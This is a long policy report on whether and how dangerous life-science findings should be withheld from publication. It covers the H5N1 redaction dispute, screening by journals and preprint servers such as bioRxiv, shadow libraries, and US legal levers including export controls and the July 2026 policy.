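In February, the World Health Organization held a meeting of 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries. They discussed redacting the papers and restricting access to the details, but concluded that international agreements and national laws made this complicated. Under one agreement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries share flu viruses and in return receive some of the benefits of the research. A country that had supplied viruses might regard secret results as a breach of the agreement and stop sending samples. The group recommended publishing both papers in full, once officials had explained to the public why the work mattered and how the laboratories had kept it safe.

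Export controls, which cover technical information as well as equipment, were another obstacle. Basic research is normally exempt, but Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explained in GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) that the exemption holds only while scientists share their results openly. Fouchier and Kawaoka lost the exemption once they agreed to restrict their papers. Redaction was supposed to be acceptable because the removed details could still be shared privately, but losing the exemption created a legal barrier to that sharing.

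The organisers of the NSABB's next meeting needed special licences from the American and Dutch governments before foreign experts could read the revised papers there. The experts received paper copies and had to give them back.

### The reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. In the NPR report that GBH carried, Michael Imperiale, a member, recalled officials saying that "it wouldn't be possible to have a sharing system for only some people". The choice seemed to be between publishing everything and nothing. His account supports that of Ken Berns, another member, who said that no agency had been willing to run the system.

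The board also had new information. At a public meeting in February, Fouchier had said that the virus spread less easily and was less harmful than early news reports suggested, according to MDedge. Members read revised manuscripts, attended a classified briefing and concluded that the data did not appear to allow immediate misuse. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that they also cited new evidence, without describing it, that knowing the mutations might improve the monitoring of wild viruses.

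The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. It said both papers still raised dual-use concerns, and it again asked the government to create a controlled-access system for future cases.

The board never said how much weight it gave to the new information and how much to the failure of the sharing plan. The practical obstacles were much the same for both papers, yet six members objected to only one of them when the board voted, so the content must have mattered as well. But the result might have been different if redaction had still been possible.

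One dissenting member thought the obstacles had influenced the whole process. In a letter to NIH that was leaked to the press, the member wrote that the review had been less about weighing risks and benefits than about "how to get us out of this difficult situation". NIH wrote back to answer the criticisms.

In April, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board's new advice, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 papers says US govt* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. *Science* published Fouchier's later in the year, after a further delay over a Dutch export licence.

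*Nature* had also commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Its editors then adopted a policy against redaction, though they could still reject a paper if security experts advised that the risks exceeded the benefits, according to Government Executive's *One of two nearly censored bird flu papers published* (2012). An editor worried about a few details would therefore have to publish them or reject the whole paper.

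### Was redaction a reasonable idea?

Several people in the dispute thought redaction was sound in principle but failed for practical reasons. The Hastings Center's *The Ethics of Knowledge* (2013) summarises a careful version of this argument, made that year by David Resnik, an ethicist at NIH. Resnik argued that preventing serious harm is the best reason for a government to restrict a paper, but that nobody could estimate how likely the H5N1 papers were to cause it. He thought this uncertainty ruled out a complete ban, leaving a choice between redaction and full publication.

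Resnik chose full publication because redaction had too many legal and practical problems. It might not have kept the details secret, since someone could have requested them under the US Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to many government records. But Resnik wanted governments, editors and scientists to work together to make redaction possible in future.

David Relman, who had voted against full publication, replied that the benefits were modest and the risks potentially grave. The other reply came from Gaymon Bennett, a research fellow in Seattle, who supported creating a way to publish redacted papers. Bennett thought it was a mistake to try to calculate the probability, because nobody can work out the odds of an event that has never happened.

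Opponents also object to redaction on scientific grounds. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, list three such objections. Other scientists cannot repeat a study without the missing data, the data may be needed to support the study's conclusions, and scientists traditionally publish what they find in free research, partly because someone may later discover a use for it.

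Controlled access would largely resolve the first two objections, because reviewers and approved scientists could still see everything. It cannot fully resolve the third, because nobody can give access in advance to people who don't yet know they will need the data. That limitation may be acceptable for a small class of very dangerous findings.

The legal and practical obstacles were serious in 2012, but governments could have removed some of them by naming an agency to run the system, agreeing on who qualified, and changing the export rules to make sharing with approved foreign scientists simple. This was much harder to do in three months, with two papers waiting and worldwide press attention. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, was still calling for a way to share withheld results with trusted researchers, and wrote that the question of who should decide remained unresolved.

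Even a working system might not have kept the mutations secret. Fouchier's group wanted many scientists to know them, and each additional reader would have made a leak more likely. Other laboratories could also have repeated the research once they knew it had succeeded. Redaction would probably have delayed the spread of the details without preventing it. The value of that delay would have depended on whether defenders could use the time.

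### The botulinum toxin and horsepox

The botulinum toxin papers of 2013 left out the toxin's genetic sequence. This time the scientists themselves, a team at California's public health department, feared that someone could use the sequence to make the toxin. The NSABB played no part, but the team consulted several federal agencies, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that scientists must put such sequences in a public database.

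Casadevall and colleagues praised the decision in an editorial with six signatories, including Relman, Imperiale and former NSABB chair Paul Keim. They knew of no earlier redaction for security reasons in the life sciences. CIDRAP's *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin* quotes their conclusion that redaction was "a feasible option" for willing journals. The case was easier than H5N1 in some ways, because the secrecy was meant to be temporary and the journal could announce the threat without publishing the sequence.

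The editorial also listed the questions the journal had left open, including how other scientists would check the claim and who would count as a responsible scientist. The signatories did not know whether the agencies in charge of export controls had formally reviewed the arrangement.

The claim that existing antitoxins failed soon proved wrong, once other laboratories had samples to test. The case showed that a journal can withhold a sequence but should first arrange independent checks. A few trusted laboratories with early access could have corrected the error without making the sequence public.

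The next major dispute, over horsepox, ended in full publication. In 2017, it became widely known through news reports that researchers in Canada had reconstructed this extinct relative of smallpox. They said the work could lead to a safer smallpox vaccine, while critics feared it would help someone recreate smallpox. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after its committee on dual-use research had reviewed it. By then, editors could not have kept the reconstruction's success secret by rejecting the paper.

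*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* groups this decision with those on the 1918 and H5N1 papers, and with one on another strain of bird flu. In all of them, the reviewers eventually favoured publication.

### Were the fears overstated, or did review come too late?

The NSABB's own record shows the same pattern. Between 2005 and 2012, it reviewed six manuscripts, and journals published all of them.

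| Subject | Received | The board's advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza virus (two papers) | 2005 | Publish, with more about the benefits | Published |
| Genetic variation in smallpox | 2005 | Publish, with more about safety and benefits | Published |
| An experimental anthrax vaccine | 2011 | Correct scientific weaknesses, which would probably remove the concern | Published |
| H5N1 influenza (two papers) | 2011 | Redact, then publish in full after revision | Published |

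Other reviewers have also found little to stop. As of 2014, Rappert could find no formal civilian review since 2003 in which the reviewers had judged that the risks of a piece of research outweighed its benefits. In 2017, the American Society for Microbiology told the National Academies that only 0.04% of the manuscripts it received each year mentioned any of the agents on the government's list for dual-use research of concern. It had rejected none solely for that reason.

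One explanation is that the fears were exaggerated. The botulinum toxin was less dangerous than its discoverers believed, and the board lowered its estimate of the H5N1 risk when it learned more. Nobody has traced an attack to any of the contested papers, but that is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If publishing a paper added a 1% chance of a disaster over 20 years, the most likely result would still be no disaster in that time.

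The way reviewers work also favours publication. Rappert observes that they usually assume research will bring benefits but expect critics to demonstrate the risks. They also judge one paper at a time, and almost any paper adds only a little to what others have published. A long series of small steps can therefore pass review even if people would have objected to the whole series at the start. The work on the 1918 virus had gone on for years before the board saw the last two papers.

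The formal record may also miss some of the restraint scientists exercise themselves. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research or how they communicated it because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be much lower. Still, counts of rejections leave out papers that scientists never wrote, and no one collects figures on rejections and redactions across all journals.

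Many journals were also poorly prepared to notice a problem. Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals, and of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use".

The other explanation is that review came too late to change much. Once a paper is finished, refusing to publish it wastes years of work and harms the scientists' careers, and colleagues may already know the result. Fouchier had spoken in Malta, and reporters had the milk paper, before officials tried to intervene. There were few legal options between open publication and classification. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that classifying the H5N1 papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Editors in such cases have usually published the papers in full and asked for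 more about safety, often adding an editorial on the research's value.

Several critics therefore wanted the decision made before an experiment began. Relman argued that the first question should be whether scientists ought to do an experiment at all. According to Relias Media's *Researchers weigh in on H5N1 research*, Ruth Faden, a member of the Fink committee, and Ruth Karron called for an international body to review such research in advance, but admitted that it would be very hard to create. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, did not trust scientists to regulate themselves and wanted the public and policymakers to oversee them.

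The H5N1 case is the best evidence for this second explanation. The board wanted a middle course and twice asked for a system to allow it, but nobody had built one before the manuscripts arrived. The outcome is therefore little help in judging whether redaction would have been wise. For most other contested papers, the two explanations are hard to separate, because late review and a small risk would both lead to publication.

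Early reviews have also found few dangerous projects. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, flagged only two grant applications for possible misuse between 2009 and early 2014, and rejected both on scientific grounds. After the US government introduced its first rules on dual-use research of concern in March 2012, NIH examined 785 projects involving the listed agents and placed ten, or about 1%, in that category.

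Seven of those ten projects involved influenza, so early review could identify the kind of work that had caused the crisis while the funder could still ask for changes. But it would probably have missed the unexpected mousepox result, and a review tied to US government grants would not have covered the horsepox work, which a private company funded. Journals will still receive some alarming papers that nobody has reviewed beforehand. Much as the NSABB did in 2011, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* calls for agreed criteria for redacting or delaying the details of such papers, and for a secure way to share them with genuine researchers.

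## Preprint servers, paywalls and shadow libraries

If a journal refuses or redacts a paper, the author can still try another journal, post the manuscript on a preprint server or put it on a personal website. The best-known disputes, such as the one over the H5N1 papers, involved famous journals and drew close attention from the US government. Most papers get no such attention, so whether anyone considers the risk depends largely on where the author sends them.

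### What journals check

Resnik and colleagues found that only 7.7% of the journals that replied to their survey had a written policy on dual-use papers. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, about 6% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years, and one editor seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two kinds of peer review. An NSABB working group surveyed selected journals at about the same time. In *Journal Review Policies WG Update*, Casadevall told the board that practices varied among journals, though he described the group's survey as anecdotal.

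By 2025, roughly half of the leading life-science journals had a relevant policy, compared with 22% of leading AI journals. The life-science figure is hard to compare with the one from Resnik's group, which had surveyed a random sample of life-science journals and not just the top ones. The difference matters for security because an author rejected by a leading journal will usually try a less prominent one, which is probably less likely to have a policy.

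Some policies rely on authors to raise the issue. The publisher Springer, in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, asks authors to disclose whether any regulations treat their study as research of concern. If so, they must name the authority that approved it and give a reference number. This works for a scientist whose institution has already reviewed the project, but it will miss a hazard that nobody has noticed. The question also fits American authors less well now that the July 2026 policy has replaced the rules on dual-use research of concern.

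WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a September 2025 meeting with large publishers, journal editors and a preprint publisher. Participants discussed author declarations, expert review and how to refer difficult cases to someone more senior, and called for publishers to take a more uniform approach. They also identified "alternative publication routes" as a weakness.

It is hard to tell how well any of these checks work. Rappert notes that after 2004 many organisations called for reviews that weigh risk against benefit, but little was said publicly about how anyone carried them out. Journals have occasionally rejected papers for security reasons, and *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* mentions one that turned down manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax. But a rejection protects the public only if the authors do not publish the same work elsewhere.

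### What preprint servers check

Preprint servers exist to release papers quickly, so their checks are lighter than those of journals. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of servers screened papers in some way before posting them. They also read the public rules of three servers that biologists use, as those rules stood in 2022.

| Server | Stated rule | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
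| medRxiv (medicine) | Screens for material that could endanger patients or the public, which may include dual-use research | Declined work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, then made an exception for the COVID-19 virus |
| bioRxiv (biology) | Makes a basic check for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk | Posted several papers on ways of engineering viruses |
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing and some biology) | Moderates papers, but its explanation does not mention dual use, safety or security | Posted at least one paper that bioRxiv had declined |

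bioRxiv had turned that last paper down because of concerns about public health, which might mean misleading medical claims and not a danger of misuse. Either way, the author needed only to find another server.

The screening at bioRxiv and medRxiv goes further than their public rules suggest. Sever (2026), who co-founded both servers, explains in the memoir *The Story behind the Science* that staff class some papers as "better after peer review" and decline to post them, leaving the authors to go to a journal. Sever told the NSABB a few years before the pandemic that research of concern would fall into this category.

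COVID-19 made the category harder to apply. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, asked what should count as creating a potential pandemic pathogen when the virus was already causing a pandemic. The servers arranged for three outside scientists, Marc Lipsitch, Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, to advise on any doubtful paper. Sever recalls that "there were few issues", although the two servers posted more than 20,000 papers on COVID-19 in about a year. That could mean that few papers were risky, or that tired staff, working seven days a week, missed the risky ones.

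Preprint servers cannot afford to send every paper to a security expert. Sever estimates that handling a preprint costs tens of dollars, while handling a journal article costs thousands. On that budget, a server can have someone glance at every paper and ask a specialist about a handful.

Declining a preprint also tends to delay publication rather than prevent it, because the author then goes to a journal. Imperiale and Casadevall found that journals almost always publish contested papers in full. The delay may still be useful because it lets a reviewer ask for changes before anything is public, whereas nobody can redact a paper after it has appeared on a server.

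Preprint servers can tighten their rules. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. It did so because of a surge in AI-written submissions, not because the papers were dangerous. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) objects that the rule gives up part of what makes a preprint server valuable. The paper mathematically models a field in which AI reviews papers and readers rely on AI summaries. If the AI is wrong and rejects papers that disagree with it, the summaries repeat its mistake, but a server that accepts everything keeps the dissenting papers available. This argument concerns scientific error rather than misuse, but it suggests that a server should screen for a narrow class of hazards and avoid judging papers more generally.

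Sever puts the share of biologists who currently post preprints at about 12%, so a journal is still the first outside check on most biological papers.

### Why many outlets weaken restraint

Suppose that editors at each outlet would accept a certain risky paper with probability p, and that the author is willing to try n outlets. If the editors decide independently, all of them refuse with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one accepts is therefore

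**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If five outlets decide independently and each has a 20% chance of publishing a paper, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A paper that four out of five editors would refuse would therefore probably still become public.

| Chance that each outlet accepts | 1 outlet | 5 outlets | 10 outlets | 20 outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
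| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a general version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, whoever is most optimistic about the result in effect decides for the group, and that person has often made the largest mistake. The problem applies to authors as well as editors, because if ten laboratories make the same discovery and nine keep quiet, the tenth can still publish.

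Editors do not decide independently. They read the same manuscript and may consult the same few experts, so if one sees a danger, the next probably will too. If all five always agreed, the chance would stay at 20%. The true figure for careful editors should lie between 20% and 67%.

The formula assumes that every outlet is equally strict, but authors can choose where to submit, which raises the figure. If one of the five does not screen for danger at all, its chance of accepting the paper is close to 100%, and the strictness of the other four makes almost no difference. Smith and Sandbrink point out that authors lose little by picking such a server. A paper in *Nature* helps a career more than one in a minor journal, but the choice of preprint server matters little.

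They therefore propose that if one server flags a paper as a possible risk, the others should refuse to post it until it has gone through suitable peer review. In the example, the first server's decision would hold for all five, and the chance of the paper appearing as a preprint would fall from 67% to 20%. Only a few large servers would have to agree, whereas a similar agreement among journals would need thousands of them. bioRxiv and medRxiv have belonged to the same non-profit since 2025, and Sever describes years of conversations with arXiv's staff about aligning their policies.

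The same agreement would make screening mistakes do more harm. A researcher whose harmless paper on viruses is wrongly flagged by one server could, without the agreement, submit it to another. Under the agreement, one screener's error would keep the paper off every server until a journal had reviewed it, which could take months. That delay would be serious in an outbreak, so the servers would need a quick appeals process.

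They would also have to exchange information about the papers they had flagged, and a leaked list would show which manuscripts experts found most worrying. Authors could still post their work on a small server outside the agreement, in a code repository or on a personal website. Smith and Sandbrink accept that authors need a reason to choose servers that screen, and expect funders and institutions to provide one.

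*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* observes, however, that a paper usually gets far more attention after it appears in a prestigious journal. Leading journals could therefore keep a finding obscure, even if not secret, by refusing to publish it. That protection has probably weakened, because an AI model can search obscure papers as easily as famous ones.

### How much risky material is on bioRxiv?

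The case for stricter screening depends partly on how many papers it would catch. In May 2026, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, published the first systematic attempt to count them. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025 and narrowed them down in stages:

- A word filter, based on American and international control lists, kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%.
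- The researchers took the 1,000 most recent of these.
- OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model scored each one from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It did this three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers averaged the results.
- They flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion, which came to 232.

If the 1,000 papers were typical of the 2,361, about 548 papers, or 1.04% of the whole collection, would have been flagged. This assumes that the word filter missed nothing and that recent papers resemble older ones.

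Nine of the 17 criteria concerned dual-use research of concern, and GPT-4.1 flagged 114 papers under them. Three concerned pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, a category in the 2024 US rules. GPT-4.1 flagged 142 papers under these, including 56 that it also flagged under the first nine. The researchers devised the other five to detect sensitive practical detail, and nobody has checked these against an established standard. Leaving them out reduces the total from 232 papers to 200, and the estimate for the whole collection to about 0.9%.

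A flag does not mean that a paper is dangerous. Sharma and colleagues looked only at titles and abstracts, not at the methods, data or code in the full papers, so they could miss a worrying method behind a dull abstract or flag work that sounds alarming but adds nothing new. They did not have experts check the flags on a large scale, and they describe the scores as agreement among algorithms, not judgements of risk.

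The scores also depended heavily on the AI model. For papers that had passed the word filter, the average score across all the criteria was 1.16 with GPT-4.1 and 0.19 with gpt-oss-120b. A count based on gpt-oss-120b would probably have been far lower, and without expert judgements there is no way to tell which model was more accurate.

GPT-4.1's results also sometimes differed across its three runs. The researchers measured agreement between the runs on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By a common rule, firm conclusions require at least 0.80 and tentative ones at least 0.67. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and only eight reached 0.67. The paper also labels its criteria inconsistently, with "weaponisation" as the eighth criterion in one chart and the ninth in a table.

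As a control, the researchers scored 500 bioRxiv papers that the word filter had rejected and 500 random arXiv papers, and both groups averaged close to zero. This shows that the method can tell papers on dangerous pathogens from papers on other subjects, but not whether it can tell a dangerous paper on pathogens from a harmless one, which is what a screener needs to do.

Earlier reviews suggest that many flags would be dropped on closer inspection. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a check of 734 research registrations at NIH from 2004 to 2008. At first, 1.6% were marked as possible research of concern, but after a more detailed review the investigators decided that none could readily be used to harm the public. Vocabulary is an especially poor guide, since roughly 20,000 papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, use the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract, and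 only 15 describe experiments that meet the US government's criteria for the dangerous kind.

The 1% figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how many papers a server might want a person to check. On that reading, screening looks practical, because about 548 papers over two years is five or six a week, which a small group of paid specialists could handle. Sharma and colleagues want servers to monitor titles and abstracts this way, while keeping summaries open and placing the riskiest methods in access-controlled repositories. Before relying on such a system, a server would need to know how often experts agree with the flags and how many risky papers the filter misses.

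### How much of the literature is free to read

Titles and abstracts are usually free even when the rest of a paper is not, and the share of papers behind a paywall has been shrinking for years.

*The State of OA* (Piwowar, Priem and colleagues, 2018) estimated that at least 28% of all scholarly articles were free to read legally. The share was 45% for articles published in 2015, the latest year it covered, and more than half for recent biomedical research. People tend to read newer papers, so they meet a paywall less often than the overall figure suggests. *The Future of OA* (2019), a follow-up by the same group, projected that 44% of all articles would be free to read by 2025 and that these would attract 70% of readers' visits.

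Public funders have driven much of this change. From 2008, NIH required the scientists it funded to make their papers free to read within 12 months of publication. In 2022, the White House told all federal agencies that fund research to end such delays. For papers accepted since 1 July 2025, NIH requires authors to deposit the accepted manuscript in PubMed Central, its free archive, which makes it public on the day the journal publishes the article.

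The NIH rule applies only to papers that a journal has accepted, so it leaves the journal's check in place and does not require anyone to release a rejected paper. It eliminates the year in which a new NIH-funded paper might have been available only to subscribers.

Sever lists five private funders that have adopted a plan requiring scientists to post preprints, including the Gates Foundation and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). According to Journal Metrics, HHMI wants the preprint online before the scientist first submits the paper to a journal, and requires a licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute the text. The preprint server therefore makes the first decision about releasing these scientists' work, and other people may legally hold copies by the time a journal editor sees the manuscript.

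Such a rule could also encourage scientists to try one server after another, since they would still have to post a paper that one server had rejected. But funders could use the same power to strengthen screening. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that funders require scientists to use servers with adequate review, which would give authors an incentive they now lack.

### What shadow libraries hold and who uses them

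Many readers turn to shadow libraries for paywalled papers. The best known is Sci-Hub, which the programmer Alexandra Elbakyan set up in Kazakhstan in 2011. *Sci-Hub Provides Access to Nearly All Scholarly Literature* (Himmelstein, Romero and colleagues, 2018) found that, as of March 2017, Sci-Hub had 68.9% of the 81.6 million scholarly articles in a register, and 85.1% of those in journals that charge readers.

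Sci-Hub's coverage is now less complete for recent work. The site largely stopped adding papers at the end of 2020, during a copyright case that publishers brought in India, although other shadow libraries have continued to collect them. A subscription article from 2015 is therefore more likely to be on Sci-Hub than one from last year. This slightly limits Sci-Hub's importance for biosecurity, since the debate over withholding research mainly concerns new findings.

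Most of what outsiders know about Sci-Hub's users comes from server records that Elbakyan gave to the journalist John Bohannon. In *Who's Downloading Pirated Papers? Everyone* (2016), Bohannon reported 28 million downloads in six months. China, India and Iran accounted for more than 10 million of them, but a quarter came from the 34 mostly wealthy members of the OECD. Some of the heaviest use was on American and European university campuses, where many readers presumably had legal access but found Sci-Hub more convenient.

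The records show where people were and which papers they wanted, but not why they wanted them. Heavy use in a particular country is not a sign of weapons research and can have other causes. Iranian scientists, for example, have had trouble paying for journals because of sanctions.

Shadow libraries may also have influenced the information AI models can provide. Court records in copyright cases show that Meta and Anthropic downloaded pirated books from them. The cases show that a developer can get an enormous collection without negotiating with each publisher, but because they concerned books rather than journal articles, they do not establish how many paywalled biology papers ended up in training data. Some publishers now sell AI companies access to their articles, so developers can also get large collections legally.

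### Accusations against Sci-Hub

Critics have called Sci-Hub a security threat because it has used the passwords of people at universities to fetch papers, a concern unrelated to biology. In 2021, the City of London Police warned students that the site had obtained some of these passwords through phishing, which means tricking people into revealing them. Elbakyan told Bohannon that many academics had donated their login details and that she had not sent any phishing emails herself, but she would not confirm where all the passwords came from.

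In December 2019, the *Washington Post* reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Elbakyan had worked with Russian military intelligence. She denied it. Publishers have also won copyright judgments against Sci-Hub in American courts, including one for $15 million in 2017.

A stolen university password is a real danger because the thief might be able to read email, personal records or unpublished research. That danger would be the same if Sci-Hub held only papers on medieval poetry, so it is not evidence either way about whether free access to published biology helps anyone cause harm. Closing the security hole would reduce the risk of intrusion but do little about any risk from the papers, which could stay online.

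No known study links shadow libraries to the misuse of biology. Such a link would be hard to find, because few people who plan an attack leave a record of where they downloaded a paper. It would also be hard to interpret, because investigators would have to show that the person could not have got the paper from a library, a colleague or the author, and that the paper made a difference to the attack or the plan.

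### Did a paywall ever work as a security measure?

Publishers built paywalls to collect money. Paywalls are poorly designed for security because they admit anyone who has paid, or whose institution has, regardless of what that person intends to do. A single article typically costs a few tens of dollars. At $40 each, 50 articles would have cost $2,000, the lower estimate of the budget for al-Qaeda's weapons programme. Al-Qaeda also recruited a scientist who could read the literature through his work.

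The people most able to misuse a risky paper are also the least likely to face a paywall. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, worked at a research institute. Paywalls do keep out some doctors and laboratory staff in poorer countries, who may need the paper to recognise or treat a disease. If a paywall stops more defenders than attackers, it is worse for security than having no paywall.

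The best argument for paywalls is that even a small obstacle puts some people off. A curious beginner who finds that an article costs $40 may give up. This is plausible for the idly curious, but someone who gives up at that point was unlikely to complete months of difficult laboratory work. Beginners also have plenty of free material, such as the YouTube videos that volunteers in the Active Site trial found most useful.

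A future trial could measure how much paywalled papers help beginners by giving a random half of the volunteers a full university subscription. If the two groups did equally well, the result would support the view that beginners are not limited by access to papers. If the subscribers did much better, free access and shadow libraries would look riskier than they do now.

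## Who has the legal power to restrict publication

The US government can keep its own research secret, but it has little power to stop a journal from printing a biology paper that someone else wrote. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) quotes the NSABB's 2016 conclusion that the government had "no authority to mandate redaction, restriction, or classification of a scientific publication" that it did not own or control. Officials have more power over scientists, who may need a government grant to do an experiment or an export licence to send the results abroad.

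### Classification and the 1985 directive

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), a 1985 presidential directive, keeps federally funded fundamental research open unless an agency classifies it. Fundamental research here means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share with colleagues. For other research, agencies can use contract clauses and export controls as well as classification, according to the Congressional Research Service.

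In biology, the term has traditionally covered anything scientists do in unclassified laboratories intending to publish it in an academic journal. A 2017 analysis that Evans and colleagues cite concluded that this definition makes it "exceedingly difficult" to control the spread of dual-use research if the scientists intend to publish and their funding terms do not prevent it.

Classification works best when officials decide on secrecy before a project starts, because they can then choose a secure laboratory and staff with security clearances. It also keeps findings from many people who would use them to protect public health, such as flu specialists in other countries, so it is a poor substitute for the limited sharing that the NSABB wanted in 2011.

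NSDD-189 is an instruction to federal agencies, not an act of Congress, so a future president could withdraw it. The constitutional protection for publishing is much harder to change.

### Free speech and weapons instructions

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, including speech the government considers risky. Evans and colleagues explain that American courts are most suspicious of restrictions based on what someone is saying. A ban on loudspeakers near a hospital at night concerns only the time, place and manner of speech, and it is lawful if it serves an important interest. An order to cut certain mutations from a flu paper is based on the paper's content, so a court would apply a test called strict scrutiny and strike the order down unless it served a compelling interest, was narrowly tailored to that interest and restricted speech no more than necessary.

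Preventing a pandemic would presumably count as a compelling interest, but the government would probably have more trouble with the rest of the test. An order to remove details that readers could find elsewhere would restrict speech without preventing much harm, and an order against a whole paper would go too far if removing one table would be enough. A temporary order might be easier to defend than a permanent one. Evans and colleagues see withholding the botulinum toxin sequence as closer to a restriction on time and place, because the scientists meant to release the sequence once an antitoxin was available.

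A prior restraint is an order that stops a paper before it appears. In the H5N1 case, the journals and scientists cooperated voluntarily, so the government never had to defend such an order in court.

Laws against spreading instructions for weapons raise a similar problem. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon discussed a ban on explaining how to make explosives from everyday materials. Such a ban seems reasonable even in a liberal country, but a government that could suppress any speech that might lead to violence could also silence radical political criticism. Scanlon answered that people could reasonably accept a ban if its wording limited it strictly to preventing harm and left no room for political censorship. Evans and colleagues think this reasoning can also justify suppressing dual-use research in exceptional cases.

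The comparison is imperfect, because a paper on how flu spreads has many more legitimate readers than a set of bomb instructions. A law could allow for this by punishing only people who spread or keep information in order to help an attack. Journals and honest authors would not risk prosecution, but the law would not stop an attacker from getting a dangerous paper. The police could use it only after learning of a suspect's plans.

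The United States also has no general biosecurity law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties beyond the rules for certain listed organisms and toxins. Those rules mainly control who may hold dangerous materials. Everything else depends on narrower laws, official guidance and self-regulation.

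### Export controls

Export controls can apply to unclassified information. The US Commerce Department keeps a list of technologies that may need an export licence, and the list includes the pathogens and toxins covered by the 2012 rules on dual-use research of concern. People who violate the controls can face fines or prison.

The Congressional Research Service describes the rule on "deemed exports", under which telling a foreign national something inside the United States counts as exporting it. A professor might therefore need a licence to explain a controlled technique to a visiting foreign student.

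Fouchier and Kawaoka lost the exemption for openly shared fundamental research when they agreed to restrict their papers. Research also loses the exemption if anyone reviews it before publication for a reason other than protecting patents or confidential business information. If a funding agency insists on checking a manuscript for security risks, the work no longer counts as fundamental research and export controls may apply.

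A mandatory government security review might catch a dangerous detail, but it could also make it illegal for the scientists to discuss their results with foreign colleagues without a licence. Controlled access could have the same effect. If a repository gave American pathogen data only to vetted users, the data would no longer be openly shared, so some foreign users might need an export licence as well as the repository's approval. Supporters of controlled access who want scientists in other countries to get restricted data quickly would therefore need changes to export law.

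Export law can also restrict a journal article directly, as it did in the H5N1 dispute. Both groups had submitted their papers to foreign journals, and Fouchier's went from Rotterdam to *Science* in the United States. The Dutch government required an export licence for his manuscript, and this delayed publication even after the NSABB and the US health secretary had supported it.

Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, so the Dutch government had authority over him, though not over *Science*. Export law thus gave one country a possible veto over a paper that the journal was willing to print and that the American government, which had paid for the research, wanted published. A licence requirement is also poorly suited to decisions about publication, because export officials may have little experience of judging the benefits of a flu study.

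### Conditions on research grants

A government has more freedom to set terms when it funds the research. The first US policy on dual-use research of concern, from March 2012, required agencies to review the projects they funded and draw up a plan to reduce the risks of any that caused concern. They could write the plan into the terms of the grant, and it could cover how the scientists would publish their results. If the plan was not enough, the agency could classify the research, stop funding it or ask the scientists to redact the paper. Redaction depended on the scientists' consent and classification was rarely practical, so the agency's main power was over funding.

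In 2014, the government required universities and other institutions to look for such research themselves. The same year, it paused funding for some gain-of-function work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses while it assessed the risks and benefits. The guidance that followed in 2017 again mentioned voluntary redaction and told agencies to consider whether they could classify results. Evans and colleagues presumed that NSDD-189 still limited the use of classification.

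The next policy, in 2024, combined oversight of dual-use research of concern with oversight of pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It applied to every federal agency that paid for such work, but the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR) reported that institutions were especially eager to see NIH's plans because NIH funded most of it. According to *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025), the government quickly rescinded the policy, so institutions had little time to use those plans.

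On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy and to suspend federal funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work. NIH announced its first steps two days later in its *Implementation Update* (2025), and on 18 June it issued a second notice on ending or suspending projects. The replacement policy came more than a year later.

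### Publication under the July 2026 policy

Under the U.S. Government policy of 20 July 2026, journals and other outlets "should consider" setting up ways to review potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Editors who receive such a manuscript "could consider" examining it more strictly than in ordinary peer review. An editor can ignore both suggestions without breaking any rule.

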